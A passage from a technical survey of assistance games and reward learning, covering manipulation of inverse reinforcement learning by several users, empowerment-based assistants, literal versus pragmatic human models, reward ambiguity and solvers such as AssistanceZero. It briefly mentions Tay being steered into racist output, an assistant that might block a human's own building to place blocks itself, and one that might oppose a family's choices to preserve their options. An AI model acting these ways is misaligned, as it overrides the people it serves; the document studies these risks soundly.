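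In the simulations, R could also lower H's total payoff by wrongly assuming that she already knew what she liked. When H picked the arm with the best record 90% of the time and a random arm otherwise, R raised her payoff by 2.13 if it had the right model of her and lowered it by 3.95 if it assumed she already knew. For the learner who switches arms after a loss, the figures were +3.75 and −1.97. All of these learners were programs, and Chan and colleagues say they don't have access to the strategies real people use.

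### Several humans

When R serves several people, it needs a rule for combining their rewards. Fickinger and colleagues mostly use the sum. Each person still cares about her own reward, so the players no longer share a payoff, and someone can gain by misleading R.

Suppose R sets a thermostat to the average of the temperatures that two people demonstrate. Ann wants 20 degrees and shows 20. Ben wants 22, so he shows 24 and gets 22. Fickinger and colleagues show that people can manipulate a common form of inverse reinforcement learning in the same way, because it matches the average features of all the demonstrations. A computer can quickly find the best misleading demonstration, so the calculation is not hard enough to prevent this. Fickinger and colleagues compare the problem to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users on Twitter in 2016. Pranksters sent it extreme messages, and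 it was making racist comments in less than 24 hours.

No rule for combining demonstrations fully solves this problem. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to the case where people care much more about what R does afterwards than about the demonstration itself. If a deterministic rule gives everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do, it either lets one person decide or allows only two outcomes.

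Their remedy is to make demonstrations matter to the people who give them. Ben is less likely to exaggerate if he has to sit in a 24-degree room while he does it. They work out the effect for a vote among three people and three options, where each person's utilities add up to 1 and R breaks ties at random. Suppose you like A best and the other two vote for B and C. An honest vote gives a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to you on average, while a vote for B gets you B. Lying is therefore better for you if B is worth more than 1/3. If you also have to live with the option you demonstrate, and care about that as much as R's choice, honesty gives you a utility of A + 1/3 and lying gives you 2B. The share of possible utilities for which lying can benefit you then falls from 1/3 to 1/9. An earlier version of Fickinger and colleagues' work gives the reduction as 1/9, but the calculation supports the later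 figures.

Serving several people can be hard even when they are all honest. Suppose two people value A at 0.55 and B at 0.45, while a third values B at 1 and A at 0. R can see from their choices that A wins two to one, but B has the higher total value, 1.9 against 1.1. R therefore needs to learn how strongly each person feels as well as which option each prefers, whereas with one reliable human it only needs to learn which option she likes best.

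### Raising the human's influence instead

All the frameworks so far need R to work out somebody's reward. Another approach is to give H more control over what happens and let her use it as she likes. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, add a term for the human's "empowerment" to the assistant's reward. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, drop the other terms and maximise what they call effective empowerment:

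𝓔 = E[ Σₜ γᵗ I(aᴴₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

Here s⁺ is the state a random number of steps in the future, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing H's current action reduces uncertainty about that state. Suppose H presses one of two door buttons, each half the time. The mutual information is 1 bit if the buttons open different doors, because the outcome shows which button she pressed, and 0 if crates block both doors. R should therefore move the crates, and it doesn't need to know which room she wants to enter.

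"Effective" means the measure uses H's actual behaviour. If she always presses the same button, her empowerment is 0 even when both doors are clear.

Myers and colleagues prove that, for a noisily rational human and a long enough horizon, √𝓔 ≤ (β/e) · J, where 𝓔 is her empowerment and J is her average reward. High empowerment therefore guarantees some minimum reward. The proof assumes that her possible reward functions are spread evenly over all the states of the world and that she can eventually reach any state. The guarantee holds only on average over those reward functions, so the reward of a particular person with a particular goal can fall below it.

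In tests with simulated humans, the method eventually matched *AvE* on a grid with two movable obstacles and did much better than it with five or more. In three layouts of the cooking game Overcooked, it scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3. A method that inferred the reward scored 60.3, 6.0 and 39.2, so it beat an assistant that acted at random (59.4, 6.0 and 69.3) in only one layout. This shows how badly an assistant can do when it infers the reward poorly, but the result comes from only one such method.

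Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models that help people write code. They reason that a programmer has little influence while typing predictable code, so the assistant should write that part and stop where she has a real choice. They take existing programs and train the assistant on the longest continuation whose probability under another language model meets a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, three tokens (short pieces of text) with probability 0.95 each pass, since their joint probability is 0.86. A fourth token with probability 0.3 lowers the joint probability to 0.26, so the suggestion ends after three.

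In tests on 554 programming problems, with a language model playing the human, the trained assistants raised the success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline that imitated the programmer's next few tokens. Ellis and colleagues also ran a study with 18 people, comparing their assistant with an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. In that study, 78% of participants said they would rather use the trained assistant (p = 0.015, or about 0.03 on a two-sided test). They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, against 6.18% of the untrained model's. But it made only about 208 suggestions per person, against 333, so people accepted roughly 17 from it and 21 from the untrained model. The participants seem to have liked being interrupted less often, though these figures don't measure whether they solved more problems.

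The study also used a much looser threshold, letting the assistant continue as long as the joint probability stayed above about 6%. *AssistanceZero* criticises autocomplete tools for predicting the user's actions instead of complementing them. I think this criticism applies here too, because the assistant learns where to stop but still writes what it predicts the user would have typed.

Empowerment needs no list of possible rewards, no prior over them and no inference from behaviour to θ, so errors in these can't mislead R. But R also can't favour the outcome H wants. In the kitchen it might put both tins within her reach, but it would have no reason to make tea for her even if she obviously wanted tea. Sometimes it would work against her. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and so has fewer options for holidays. An assistant that maximised their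 options might try to stop them. The designer also has to decide whose influence to raise, since one person's control can come at another's expense.

### Which one to use

CIRL suits a person who knows what she wants, understands how the robot will interpret her, and is present while it works. Helping a surgeon or cook who is too busy to think about the robot is closer to a hidden-goal problem. If the person only gives instructions, the supervision POMDP is simpler and keeps her orders separate from the robot's actions. Inverse reward design fits a robot that already has a written reward and is about to enter conditions its designer didn't test. Interactive inverse reinforcement learning is worth the trouble when the robot can safely change the person's surroundings and she can see the changes.

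For a large language model with many users, reward learning is still much easier to carry out than a full assistance game. A developer who chooses it should expect to lose the benefits of having the system ask questions later, and should check whether the system has learned to please its raters. If users are trying something new to them, their early choices are weak evidence of what they like, and the assistive bandit is the better framework. If users want different things from the same system, the developer has to decide how to weigh their preferences and consider what each user could gain by exaggerating.

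I would use empowerment where nobody can write down a believable set of goals but more control for the human is almost always welcome, as with clearing obstacles or typing boilerplate. It is a poor choice for tasks where helping means committing to one option.

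## Modelling how the human's actions reveal the objective

What R learns from H's actions depends on its model of how she chooses them. Two robots with the same prior but different human models can watch the same person and reach opposite conclusions. The main choice is between a literal robot, which assumes that H acts as she would if she were alone, and a pragmatic robot, which assumes that she chooses her actions partly to inform it.

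### Taking actions literally

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods interpret actions literally. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, by Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac of Princeton University, shows how this can leave a person with no way to get what she wants.

In their example, H and R take turns placing four blocks, and H wants one of two Tetris shapes, one wide and one tall. H places the first block and R puts the second on top of it, which is correct for both shapes. The wide shape then needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. H places the third block and R places the fourth.

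If H ignores R and wants the wide shape, she has to put her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, either position is fine, so a literal robot expects her to choose each half the time. Let b be R's prior probability that she wants the wide shape. When R sees her put a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

P(wide | side) = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

Lazarski and Fisac call this an inference ceiling. The formula already assumes that H makes no mistakes, and a robot that expects some mistakes ends up with an even lower probability.

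With b = 0.2, the ceiling is 0.4/1.2, or 1/3. R still thinks the tall shape is twice as likely, so it completes the tall shape by putting the last block on top. H could put her own block on top instead, but then R becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and finishes it with a block at the side, so she gets the wrong shape either way. This happens whenever b is below 1/3, because 2b/(1 + b) is then below 1/2.

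The calculation extends to any number of goals. R rules out every goal for which H's action would have been a mistake, divides the prior probability of each remaining goal by the number of actions that are equally good for it, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. R learns nothing from H's first block because placing a block is the only sensible move for both shapes. *One Step to Alignment* (Lazarski, 2026), a Princeton senior thesis, had described the ceiling a few months earlier.

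The ceiling limits what R can learn from one action, and the block task ends before H gets another turn. In a longer task, a second equally informative action would raise R's belief from 1/3 to 1/2, and a third action would raise it to 2/3.

### Taking actions as signals

Now suppose H knows that R is trying to work out what she wants. She could put her block on top whenever she wants the tall shape, so that a block at the side always means the wide one. Lazarski and Fisac derive this convention from a chain of four simulated players, where each player after the first responds to the one before. A correct block earns 1 and an incorrect block costs 1:

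| H's block | R's block | Reward if H wants wide | Reward if H wants tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

The following steps use b = 0.2 again.

- H0 is a person who ignores R. She chooses the side if she wants the wide shape, and either position if she wants the tall one.
- R1 is a literal robot that assumes it is working with H0. After a block at the side, it expects to earn 2 × 1/3 = 0.67 from the side and 2 × 2/3 = 1.33 from the top. After a block on top, it expects 2 from the side and 0 from the top. R1 is also noisily rational, with its own reliability βᴿ. If βᴿ = 1, it chooses the side with probability 0.34 after H chooses the side, and the top with probability 0.12 after H chooses the top.
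- H2 is a person who anticipates R1. If she wants the wide shape, the side earns her 2 × 0.34 = 0.68 on average, while the top earns −2 × 0.12 = −0.24. If she wants the tall shape, the side earns 2 × 0.66 = 1.32 and the top earns 2 × 0.88 = 1.76. She therefore chooses the side for the wide shape and the top for the tall one.
- R3 is a pragmatic robot that assumes it is working with H2. When it sees a block at the side, it becomes certain that she wants the wide shape, and when it sees one on top, it becomes certain that she wants the tall shape. It then finishes the right shape and the pair earns 2.

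So a block at the side moves R3's belief to 1, though it moved R1's belief only from 0.2 to 1/3. When she wanted the tall shape, H0 didn't care where she put her block. H2 does care, because R1 is less likely to make a mistake after a block on top.

R3 puts its own block at the side in both cases, so a robot with no beliefs that always put the last block there would do just as well with H2. The example therefore shows how a literal robot can take control away from H, but it isn't a demanding test of pragmatic inference.

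The convention also depends on R1 making mistakes. If R1 always chose its best reply, it would build the tall shape whatever H2 did, and she would have no reason to prefer either position. With βᴿ = 10, the difference between her two options is about 0.0025. She would need a β of more than 1,000 to choose the right one 95% of the time, compared with about 7 when βᴿ = 1. Lazarski and Fisac's main result assumes a perfectly rational human, who acts on even the smallest difference. Real people would have to find the convention some other way. The paper compares the convention to a Schelling focal point, an option that people settle on without discussion because it stands out, like noon for a meeting.

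One round of this reasoning is enough if the game meets two conditions:

- The signals are disjoint, meaning that no action is best for H2 under two different goals.
- The signals are free, meaning that after any of them the pair can still earn as much as if R had known the goal from the start.

Lazarski and Fisac call such a game action-separable and prove that H2 and R3 are an optimal pair in it if both are perfectly rational. No pair can do better than one in which R already knows the goal, so adding an H4 and an R5 would gain nothing.

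These conditions are restrictive. The paperclip example fails the second, because the teacher gives up some of her own reward to inform R. The first requires every goal to have at least one action of its own, so a person with ten possible actions can signal at most ten goals in one step, far fewer than *AssistanceZero*'s Minecraft environment contains. Lazarski and Fisac leave for future work actions that only narrow down the goal.

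Their algorithm, Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response, checks the conditions and finds the signals:

1. Work out what H0 would do under each goal.
2. For each action open to H, compute R1's belief and its noisy reply.
3. For each goal, find the actions that earn H2 the most.
4. Stop if an action appears under two goals or gives up any reward.
5. Otherwise, return the list of signals. When H acts, R looks up her goal and gives the best reply for it.

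The running time is proportional to |Θ| × |Aᴴ| × |Aᴿ|, the number of goals times the number of actions open to H times the number open to R. For the two shapes, that is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. This estimate covers a single state and assumes that the value of every outcome when R knows the goal has already been computed. In a large environment, computing those values can be most of the computation. If the check fails, the algorithm doesn't supply a policy, and the builder needs a different method.

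### When people don't teach

A pragmatic robot can misunderstand someone who isn't trying to tell it anything. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that this is at least as bad as the opposite mistake. If U is the payoff the two players share, then in any common-payoff game

U(H2, R3) ≥ U(H2, R1) ≥ U(H0, R1) ≥ U(H0, R3)

The proof takes three steps. R3 is the best response to H2, so R1 can't do better with H2 than R3 does. H2 adapts to R1, so she does at least as well with R1 as H0 does. R1 is the best response to H0, so R3 can't do better with H0 than R1 does.

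In the block task with b = 0.2, if the robots choose their best replies and the people make no mistakes, the pairs build the right shape this often:

| Robot | Human | She wants wide | She wants tall | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic (R3) | Teaches (H2) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Literal (R1) | Teaches (H2) | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Literal (R1) | Acts as if alone (H0) | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Pragmatic (R3) | Acts as if alone (H0) | 100% | 50% | 60% |

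The pragmatic robot fails when someone who wants the tall shape happens to start at the side, because it treats an arbitrary choice as a clear signal of the objective.

There is good evidence that people teach when asked to. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues model a teacher who chooses demonstrations based on what an observer would conclude from them. In two experiments, people's behaviour matched the model's qualitative predictions.

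Milli and Dragan used data from one of these experiments to compare the robots. Sixty online participants moved around a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or lost the participant 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. In half the conditions, participants did no teaching and earned points only for their own moves. In the teaching condition, they were also paid for the points of another person who would learn from their demonstration. These participants more often visited several safe colours, and some moved in loops over safe tiles.

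The literal robot guessed the reward function at least as well as the pragmatic one even when people were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. When people were not teaching, the pragmatic robot did worst of all. One reason is that people vary. The literal model fit 89.7% of participants who weren't teaching better, but the teaching model fit only 70.0% of those who were better. In a simulation where 70% of people taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%. This was still better than the literal robot's, so the mixture of people explains only part of the result. The participants must also have differed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan didn't identify.

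Predicting people better doesn't necessarily fix this. A model in which teachers choose half their actions literally predicted the participants much better, but the pragmatic robot did no better with it. Milli and Dragan prove that a better predictor can even be worse for inference. The numbers in their proof can be applied to the kitchen example. Suppose that of three people who want coffee, two reach for the coffee tin and one for the kettle, and that of six people who want tea, four reach for the tea tin and two for the kettle.

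In one model, both groups reach for the kettle a third of the time, which matches the data exactly. In another, tea drinkers do so two thirds of the time. The accurate model makes the observed actions four times as likely. But under that model, reaching for the kettle is no evidence of what the person wants, while under the inaccurate one it is evidence for tea, which is correct in two cases out of three. If R starts from even odds, the inaccurate model gives the nine true preferences a joint probability of 0.148, against 0.125 for the accurate one. The accurate model does worse here because the even prior is wrong, since two thirds of the observations come from tea drinkers. A builder should therefore test how often R infers the right goal, as well as how well it predicts actions.

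Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control over the outcome even when its model of them is inaccurate. The table supports this, since someone who wants the wide shape can never get it from the literal robot, while anyone can get either shape from the pragmatic robot once she knows how it interprets her. But Milli and Dragan measured how well robots understand people as they already behave, and Lazarski and Fisac didn't test their robot on people. The literal reading seems safer for strangers and first-time users, while the pragmatic one makes more sense for regular users who can see what the robot concluded and adjust.

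### Different objectives, same behaviour

R can't always identify the reward function even if its human model is exactly right. Suppose H can walk from her desk to the kitchen either directly or through the hall, and γ = 0.9. Here are two reward functions she might have:

| Step | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Desk to kitchen | 1 | 1 |
| Desk to hall | 0 | 9 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | −9 |
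| **Total through the hall** | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9 |

Suppose the human, H, has one of two objectives, A or B. Under A she doesn't care about entering the hall, while under B she loves entering it and hates leaving. The direct route is worth 1 and the other route 0.9 under both objectives, so H behaves the same way and, if she is noisily rational, errs equally often.

This is an example of potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ with

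r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is 10 in the hall and 0 elsewhere. H gets extra reward when she enters the hall and loses a larger amount when she leaves. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that expert behaviour in a fixed environment can't remove this ambiguity, however much of it R observes.

The ambiguity is harmless as long as R plans with the same discount factor in the same environment, because A and B then rank every policy in the same order. But if R learns B and plans with a discount factor of 0.8, the route through the hall is worth 9 − 0.8 × 9 = 1.8, so R takes it. Under A, the same route would be worth only 0.8.

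Perfectly optimal behaviour is even less informative, because it doesn't show how much worse the other options are. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows exactly what remains ambiguous about the objective under each of the standard human models.

### Separating goals from mistakes

So far R has known how H turns her goals into actions. If R has to learn this as well, it can infer almost nothing about what she wants from her behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair (p, r). The reward function r is what she wants, and the planner p turns a reward function into a policy. R observes only the resulting policy, p(r).

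Suppose H reaches for the coffee tin every morning. All of these explanations fit:

- She wants coffee and is good at getting it.
- She wants to avoid coffee and reliably does the opposite of what she wants.
- She wants nothing, and would reach for the tin whatever her reward function was.
- She gets a reward for whatever she happens to do, and so never makes a mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every policy if R can choose the planner freely. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. More observations don't help, even if they come from many different environments. Whatever R does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function it can't rule out.

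Preferring simple explanations, the usual way to choose among many, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation. A program can turn a sensible explanation into its opposite just by reversing the signs of the reward and the planner, so both are about equally simple. The programs for the explanations in which H wants nothing or never errs need little more than a description of her behaviour.

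A realistic explanation also has to include her biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They conclude that the realistic explanation is probably more complex than the absurd ones, but they argue for this informally and call it a conjecture. The proof that every reward function fits doesn't depend on it.

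An assistance game avoids the problem by fixing the human model in advance. For example, the noisily rational model requires β ≥ 0, which rules out people who tend to choose what they like least. When H chooses once between tins, a negative β with the opposite rewards predicts the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative because R can't learn them from observation alone. They also point out that people often agree about what someone else wants, so people must already share such assumptions. A builder could try to write these down, but nobody has a complete list.

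### How much a wrong human model matters

A wrong human model distorts what R learns, as well as affecting whether R accepts being switched off. In one example from *Human irrationality*, a person heads for a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. If R assumes she is noisily rational, it concludes that she must value the small reward nearly as much as the large one. In the paper's simulations, wrongly assuming noisy rationality did much more damage than the irrational behaviour itself. When R had the right model, some kinds of irrationality even made the reward easier to infer.

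Even very small errors in R's model of H can lead R to infer the wrong objective. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if they rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that if R's assumed discount factor differs from H's at all, then for any number below 0.5, there is a reward function for which R's error can be larger than that number. The same is true if R is wrong about how H's actions change the world.

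For example, if reward B is changed to give 90 for entering the hall and −99 for leaving it, the route through the hall is still worth 90 − 89.1 = 0.9 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.89, it is worth 1.89, so an error of 0.01 in γ is enough to send R the wrong way. With a larger reward and penalty, a smaller error would do the same.

In the other case, H might be walking on ice, where a step to the right takes her right, up and right, or down and right, each a third of the time. One reward function gives 1 for all three moves, while another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so she walks right under either. If R thinks she was on dry ground, where steps go straight, it can't tell from her behaviour that it has the wrong function, even though the two disagree about whether moving straight right is good.

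If R knows H's complete policy, assuming the wrong β does no harm by this measure, because it only rescales the inferred reward and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But with little data, β matters a lot, as it did after the single reach in the kitchen.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also find that a tiny error in the human model can ruin the inference, but their example requires a person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions R observes. Under a further assumption, they prove that

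E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(true policy ‖ assumed policy)]

Here θ* is the true parameter and θ̂ is R's estimate. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much H's real action probabilities differ from the ones R assumes. As the human model improves by this measure, the guaranteed limit on the error falls in proportion. The assumption is that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in θ, with c measuring how strongly. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as θ increases, it can't become more attractive again. Hong and colleagues say this seems natural for many people's behaviour but give a simple navigation problem where it fails.

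They also tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. R had to infer where the pad was from how they played. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then moved R's human model step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation. R's error fell as the model improved, with no sudden failures. This is encouraging, but R had only one number to learn, and every change moved its model directly towards the players' actual behaviour, whereas someone improving a model in practice doesn't know which direction that is.

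The two results differ mainly in which reward functions they allow. Skalse and Abate consider the worst case over all reward functions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one value of θ fits the data, which excludes the ambiguity in the hall example. A builder who knows that every step is worth between −1 and 1 can also rule out the reward of 90 for entering the hall. A narrow Θ therefore protects against implausible reward functions that fit the data, as long as it still contains the true one.

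### Remedies and their limits

For potential shaping, the simplest remedy is to fix some rewards in advance. If R knows that the step from the hall to the kitchen is worth 1, it can reject reward B. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) develops methods of this kind, which choose one reward function from all those that fit. The choice is right only if the builder knows the rewards she fixes. And if the human model is wrong about how H behaves, the method still returns a single reward function, but it may not be H's.

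R can also watch H in different environments. Earlier work showed that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to remove the ambiguity. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets R choose the environments from a fixed list. R first tries each in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one that should most reduce its remaining uncertainty. In experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that worked equally well across environments. The paper also proves that the loss from using the learned reward in the listed environments shrinks roughly as 1/n after n rounds.

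The method suits a laboratory that can cheaply change the weight or friction of an object but has to pay a skilled operator for each demonstration. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is noisily optimal, with a known level of noise. The guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the expert falls short of this standard. Changing the environment doesn't separate a person's goals from her irrationality, because someone who always does the opposite of what she wants can do so in every environment.

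The remaining option is to improve the model of the human. Researchers have built models of people who avoid risk, or who value the near future too highly and later change their minds. Others have tried to learn people's biases from data, but Skalse and Abate report that this has run into serious practical difficulties. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* adds that even models that include biases usually assume a fixed policy, although people get better at a task as they practise.

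The most direct check is to give people goals and see whether R can recover them, as Milli and Dragan did with the coloured tiles. Because the experimenter knows θ, she can compare literal and pragmatic robots, or robots that assume different human biases, by how often they infer it correctly. She should include both people who have never met the robot and people who know it well. But people may pursue an assigned goal differently from one of their own, and the true θ for their own goals can't be observed directly.

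## Computing what the human and the robot should do

A builder who has written down the game and chosen a model of the human still needs a policy for R. For small problems, she can compute the best pair of policies exactly. For large ones, she has to accept a weaker solution, such as a good response to a fixed model of H, a pair of policies improved over many rounds, or a plan made only one question ahead.

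### Turning two players into one

An assistance game is a special case of a decentralised POMDP, in which several players share a payoff but observe different things. Decentralised POMDPs are much harder to solve than ordinary POMDPs because each player has to allow for everything the others might have seen, and general algorithms for them take doubly exponential time. If a player privately observes one of two signals at each step, there are 1,024 possible histories after ten steps, and her policy must specify an action for each.

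Hadfield-Menell and colleagues get around this with an imaginary coordinator, a device from control theory. The coordinator sees whatever H and R both see, but not θ. At each step, it gives R an action and gives H a rule that assigns an action to each possible θ. H knows θ, so she takes the action the rule assigns to it. In the cooking task, the coordinator might tell R to make meat, and tell H to make bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup.

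This leaves one decision-maker, who faces an ordinary POMDP. Each of its |S|·|Θ| hidden states combines a world state with a reward parameter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy in the POMDP that earns the same reward. In a general decentralised problem, the hidden state would also have to include each player's private history, so the number of states would grow exponentially with the length of the game. CIRL avoids this growth because H learns θ at the start and both players see everything that happens afterwards.

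The construction also explains why R can forget the details of the past. The coordinator knows which rule H is following, so she can infer from H's action which values of θ are still possible. If H makes tomatoes under the rule above, H wants soup. If the rule had been to make bread in both cases, H's action would have revealed nothing about θ. Two histories that end in the same world state and the same belief have the same possible futures, with the same probabilities, so the same actions are optimal after both. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which R's action depends only on the current state and R's belief, and H's action depends only on those and θ. H can keep track of R's belief because she has seen everything R has.

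This result justifies approximate methods that depend only on the belief, such as having H and R take turns computing best responses. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* needs just one such turn, but only when each goal has its own signal that H can send without losing reward.

### Removing the exponential factor

Although the coordinator has few hidden states, she has a great many actions. A rule for H picks one of |Aᴴ| actions for each θ, so there are |Aᴴ| raised to the power |Θ| rules, and the coordinator can combine each with any action for R. With three ingredients and the option of doing nothing, both players have four actions:

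| Recipes | Rules for H | Coordinator's actions | R's actions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 64 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 4,194,304 | 4 |

Malik and colleagues found a way to search over only the last column. Exact POMDP solvers work backwards from the end of the game, building conditional plans for R. A conditional plan σ consists of an immediate action aᴿ and a further plan v(aᴴ) for each action H might take. For each plan, the solver stores a value α_σ(s) for every hidden state s, which here includes θ. A Bellman update computes these values from the values of later plans.

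The standard update treats H's rule as part of the coordinator's choice and tries all the rules. But H knows both the world state and θ, and the solver has already worked out how R will continue after each of her actions. It can therefore look up her best action directly:

α_σ(s) = r(s) + γ · max over aᴴ of Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) · α_v(aᴴ)(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and α_v(aᴴ) holds the values of the plan that R switches to after aᴴ.

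Suppose R's plan is to make meat now, then finish the soup if H makes tomatoes and a sandwich if she does anything else. If H wants soup, making tomatoes leads to a reward and her other three actions don't, so the solver records the value of making tomatoes for soup. It then does the same for a sandwich. With five recipes, this takes 20 comparisons instead of a search through 1,024 rules. The result is the same, because the best rule for a given plan consists of the best action for each θ taken separately.

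The same trick lets the builder drop the assumption that H is perfectly rational. The solver averages over H's actions instead of taking the maximum, weighting each action by how likely it is given its Q-value. This works for any human model in which action probabilities depend on Q-values, including the noisily rational one. H may now choose the wrong action, but the method still assumes that she knows R's entire plan, including how R would have responded to actions she didn't take.

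The new method was much faster than the standard one. With two ingredients and two recipes, the standard method took 4.4 seconds and the new one took 0.07. With three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four or more, the standard method ran out of memory on a 16 GB machine, while the new one solved the six-recipe problem in 0.31 seconds.

Adding ingredients made the problem harder than adding recipes did, because R's plan needs a continuation for every action H might take. Before the solver discards any, there are 3 × 3³ = 81 two-step plans with two ingredients, 4 × 4⁴ = 1,024 with three and 7 × 7⁷, or about 5.8 million, with six. With three ingredients, the standard method hadn't finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds. For problems with more ingredients, Malik and colleagues built the update into approximate solvers, including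 one that samples possible futures instead of listing them all. The sampling solver handled six and seven ingredients within 30,000 samples, and neither of the methods it was compared with did.

### Who does the work, the teacher or the robot?

In one optimal solution that Malik and colleagues found with these tools, H prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here R can infer from it that she doesn't want soup. The optimal pair made the right dish every time, while a pair in which H ignored R and R interpreted her literally failed up to half the time.

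That comparison changes both players at once. A further simulation, with three ingredients and four recipes, paired four kinds of robot with four kinds of human. Averaged over the robots, the two humans who taught succeeded 94% and 91% of the time, and the two who acted as if alone succeeded 70% and 41% of the time. Averaged over the humans, three of the robots succeeded about 76% of the time and the fourth 66%. A perfectly rational teacher did equally well whether the robot expected a teacher or a perfectly rational expert acting alone. So most of the benefit in this kitchen came from H's teaching, and making R more sophisticated added little.

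Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 12 people, which they call very preliminary. Each person cooked with a "student" robot that expected teaching and an "observer" robot that didn't. Participants knew which robot was which and played once with each at each of four difficulty levels. The student robot's overall advantage was not significant (p = 0.08), although it did significantly better with five recipes. Ten of the 12 preferred it. Milli and Dragan found no such advantage for a pragmatic robot, but their participants were teaching another person, and nobody had told them how a robot would interpret them. Many people in the pilot, however, said they behaved much the same way with both robots.

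### Ten to the power of 400 goals

Even the faster solver goes through Θ one value at a time. In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues study a game with too many values to list. H builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game made of cubic blocks, and R helps without seeing the design. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. There are over 20,000 possible actions, about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses and up to 1,500 steps in an episode. The pair gains 1 point for each action that brings the building one block closer to the design and loses 1 for each that takes it further away.

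Laidlaw and colleagues fix a model of H, rather than computing H's half of the optimal pair, and look for R's best response to that model. The problem is again a single-agent POMDP, which makes it manageable, but R then learns to help the modelled human, who may not resemble a real one.

They first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy according to the rewards it collects. R learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, R did not know what H was building, so most of the blocks it placed were wrong and it learned to avoid placing any. H's actions also affected the shared reward, which made it harder to tell which of R's actions helped. Rewarding R only for its own blocks helped slightly, but they warn that this could be dangerous, because R might learn to stop H from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

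Their own algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates working out what H wants from deciding what to do about it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman level at Go and chess by searching through possible continuations. AlphaZero knows the rules and can tell who has won. In an assistance game, the next state depends on what H does and the reward depends on θ, so R has to predict both. A neural network reads the history of the game and gives four outputs:

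- how promising each of R's actions looks
- how much reward is still to come
- how likely each action by H is
- how likely each block type is at each location in the finished house

The last output makes the number of goals manageable by using 11,000 probabilities, one for each block type at each location, instead of one for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. These probabilities are enough to estimate immediate rewards because the rewards add up block by block. If R assigns a location a 70% chance of being stone in the goal house and a 30% chance of being air, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If the chances were 40% and 60%, it would be worth −0.2, and R should do something else until it has more information.

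To choose an action, R runs a tree search:

1. It picks an action for itself, favouring ones that have done well so far in the search, that the network recommends or that it has rarely tried.
2. It samples an action for H from the network's prediction and works out the next state.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted house.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't yet examined, adds the network's estimate of the reward still to come and updates the values of the actions that led there.

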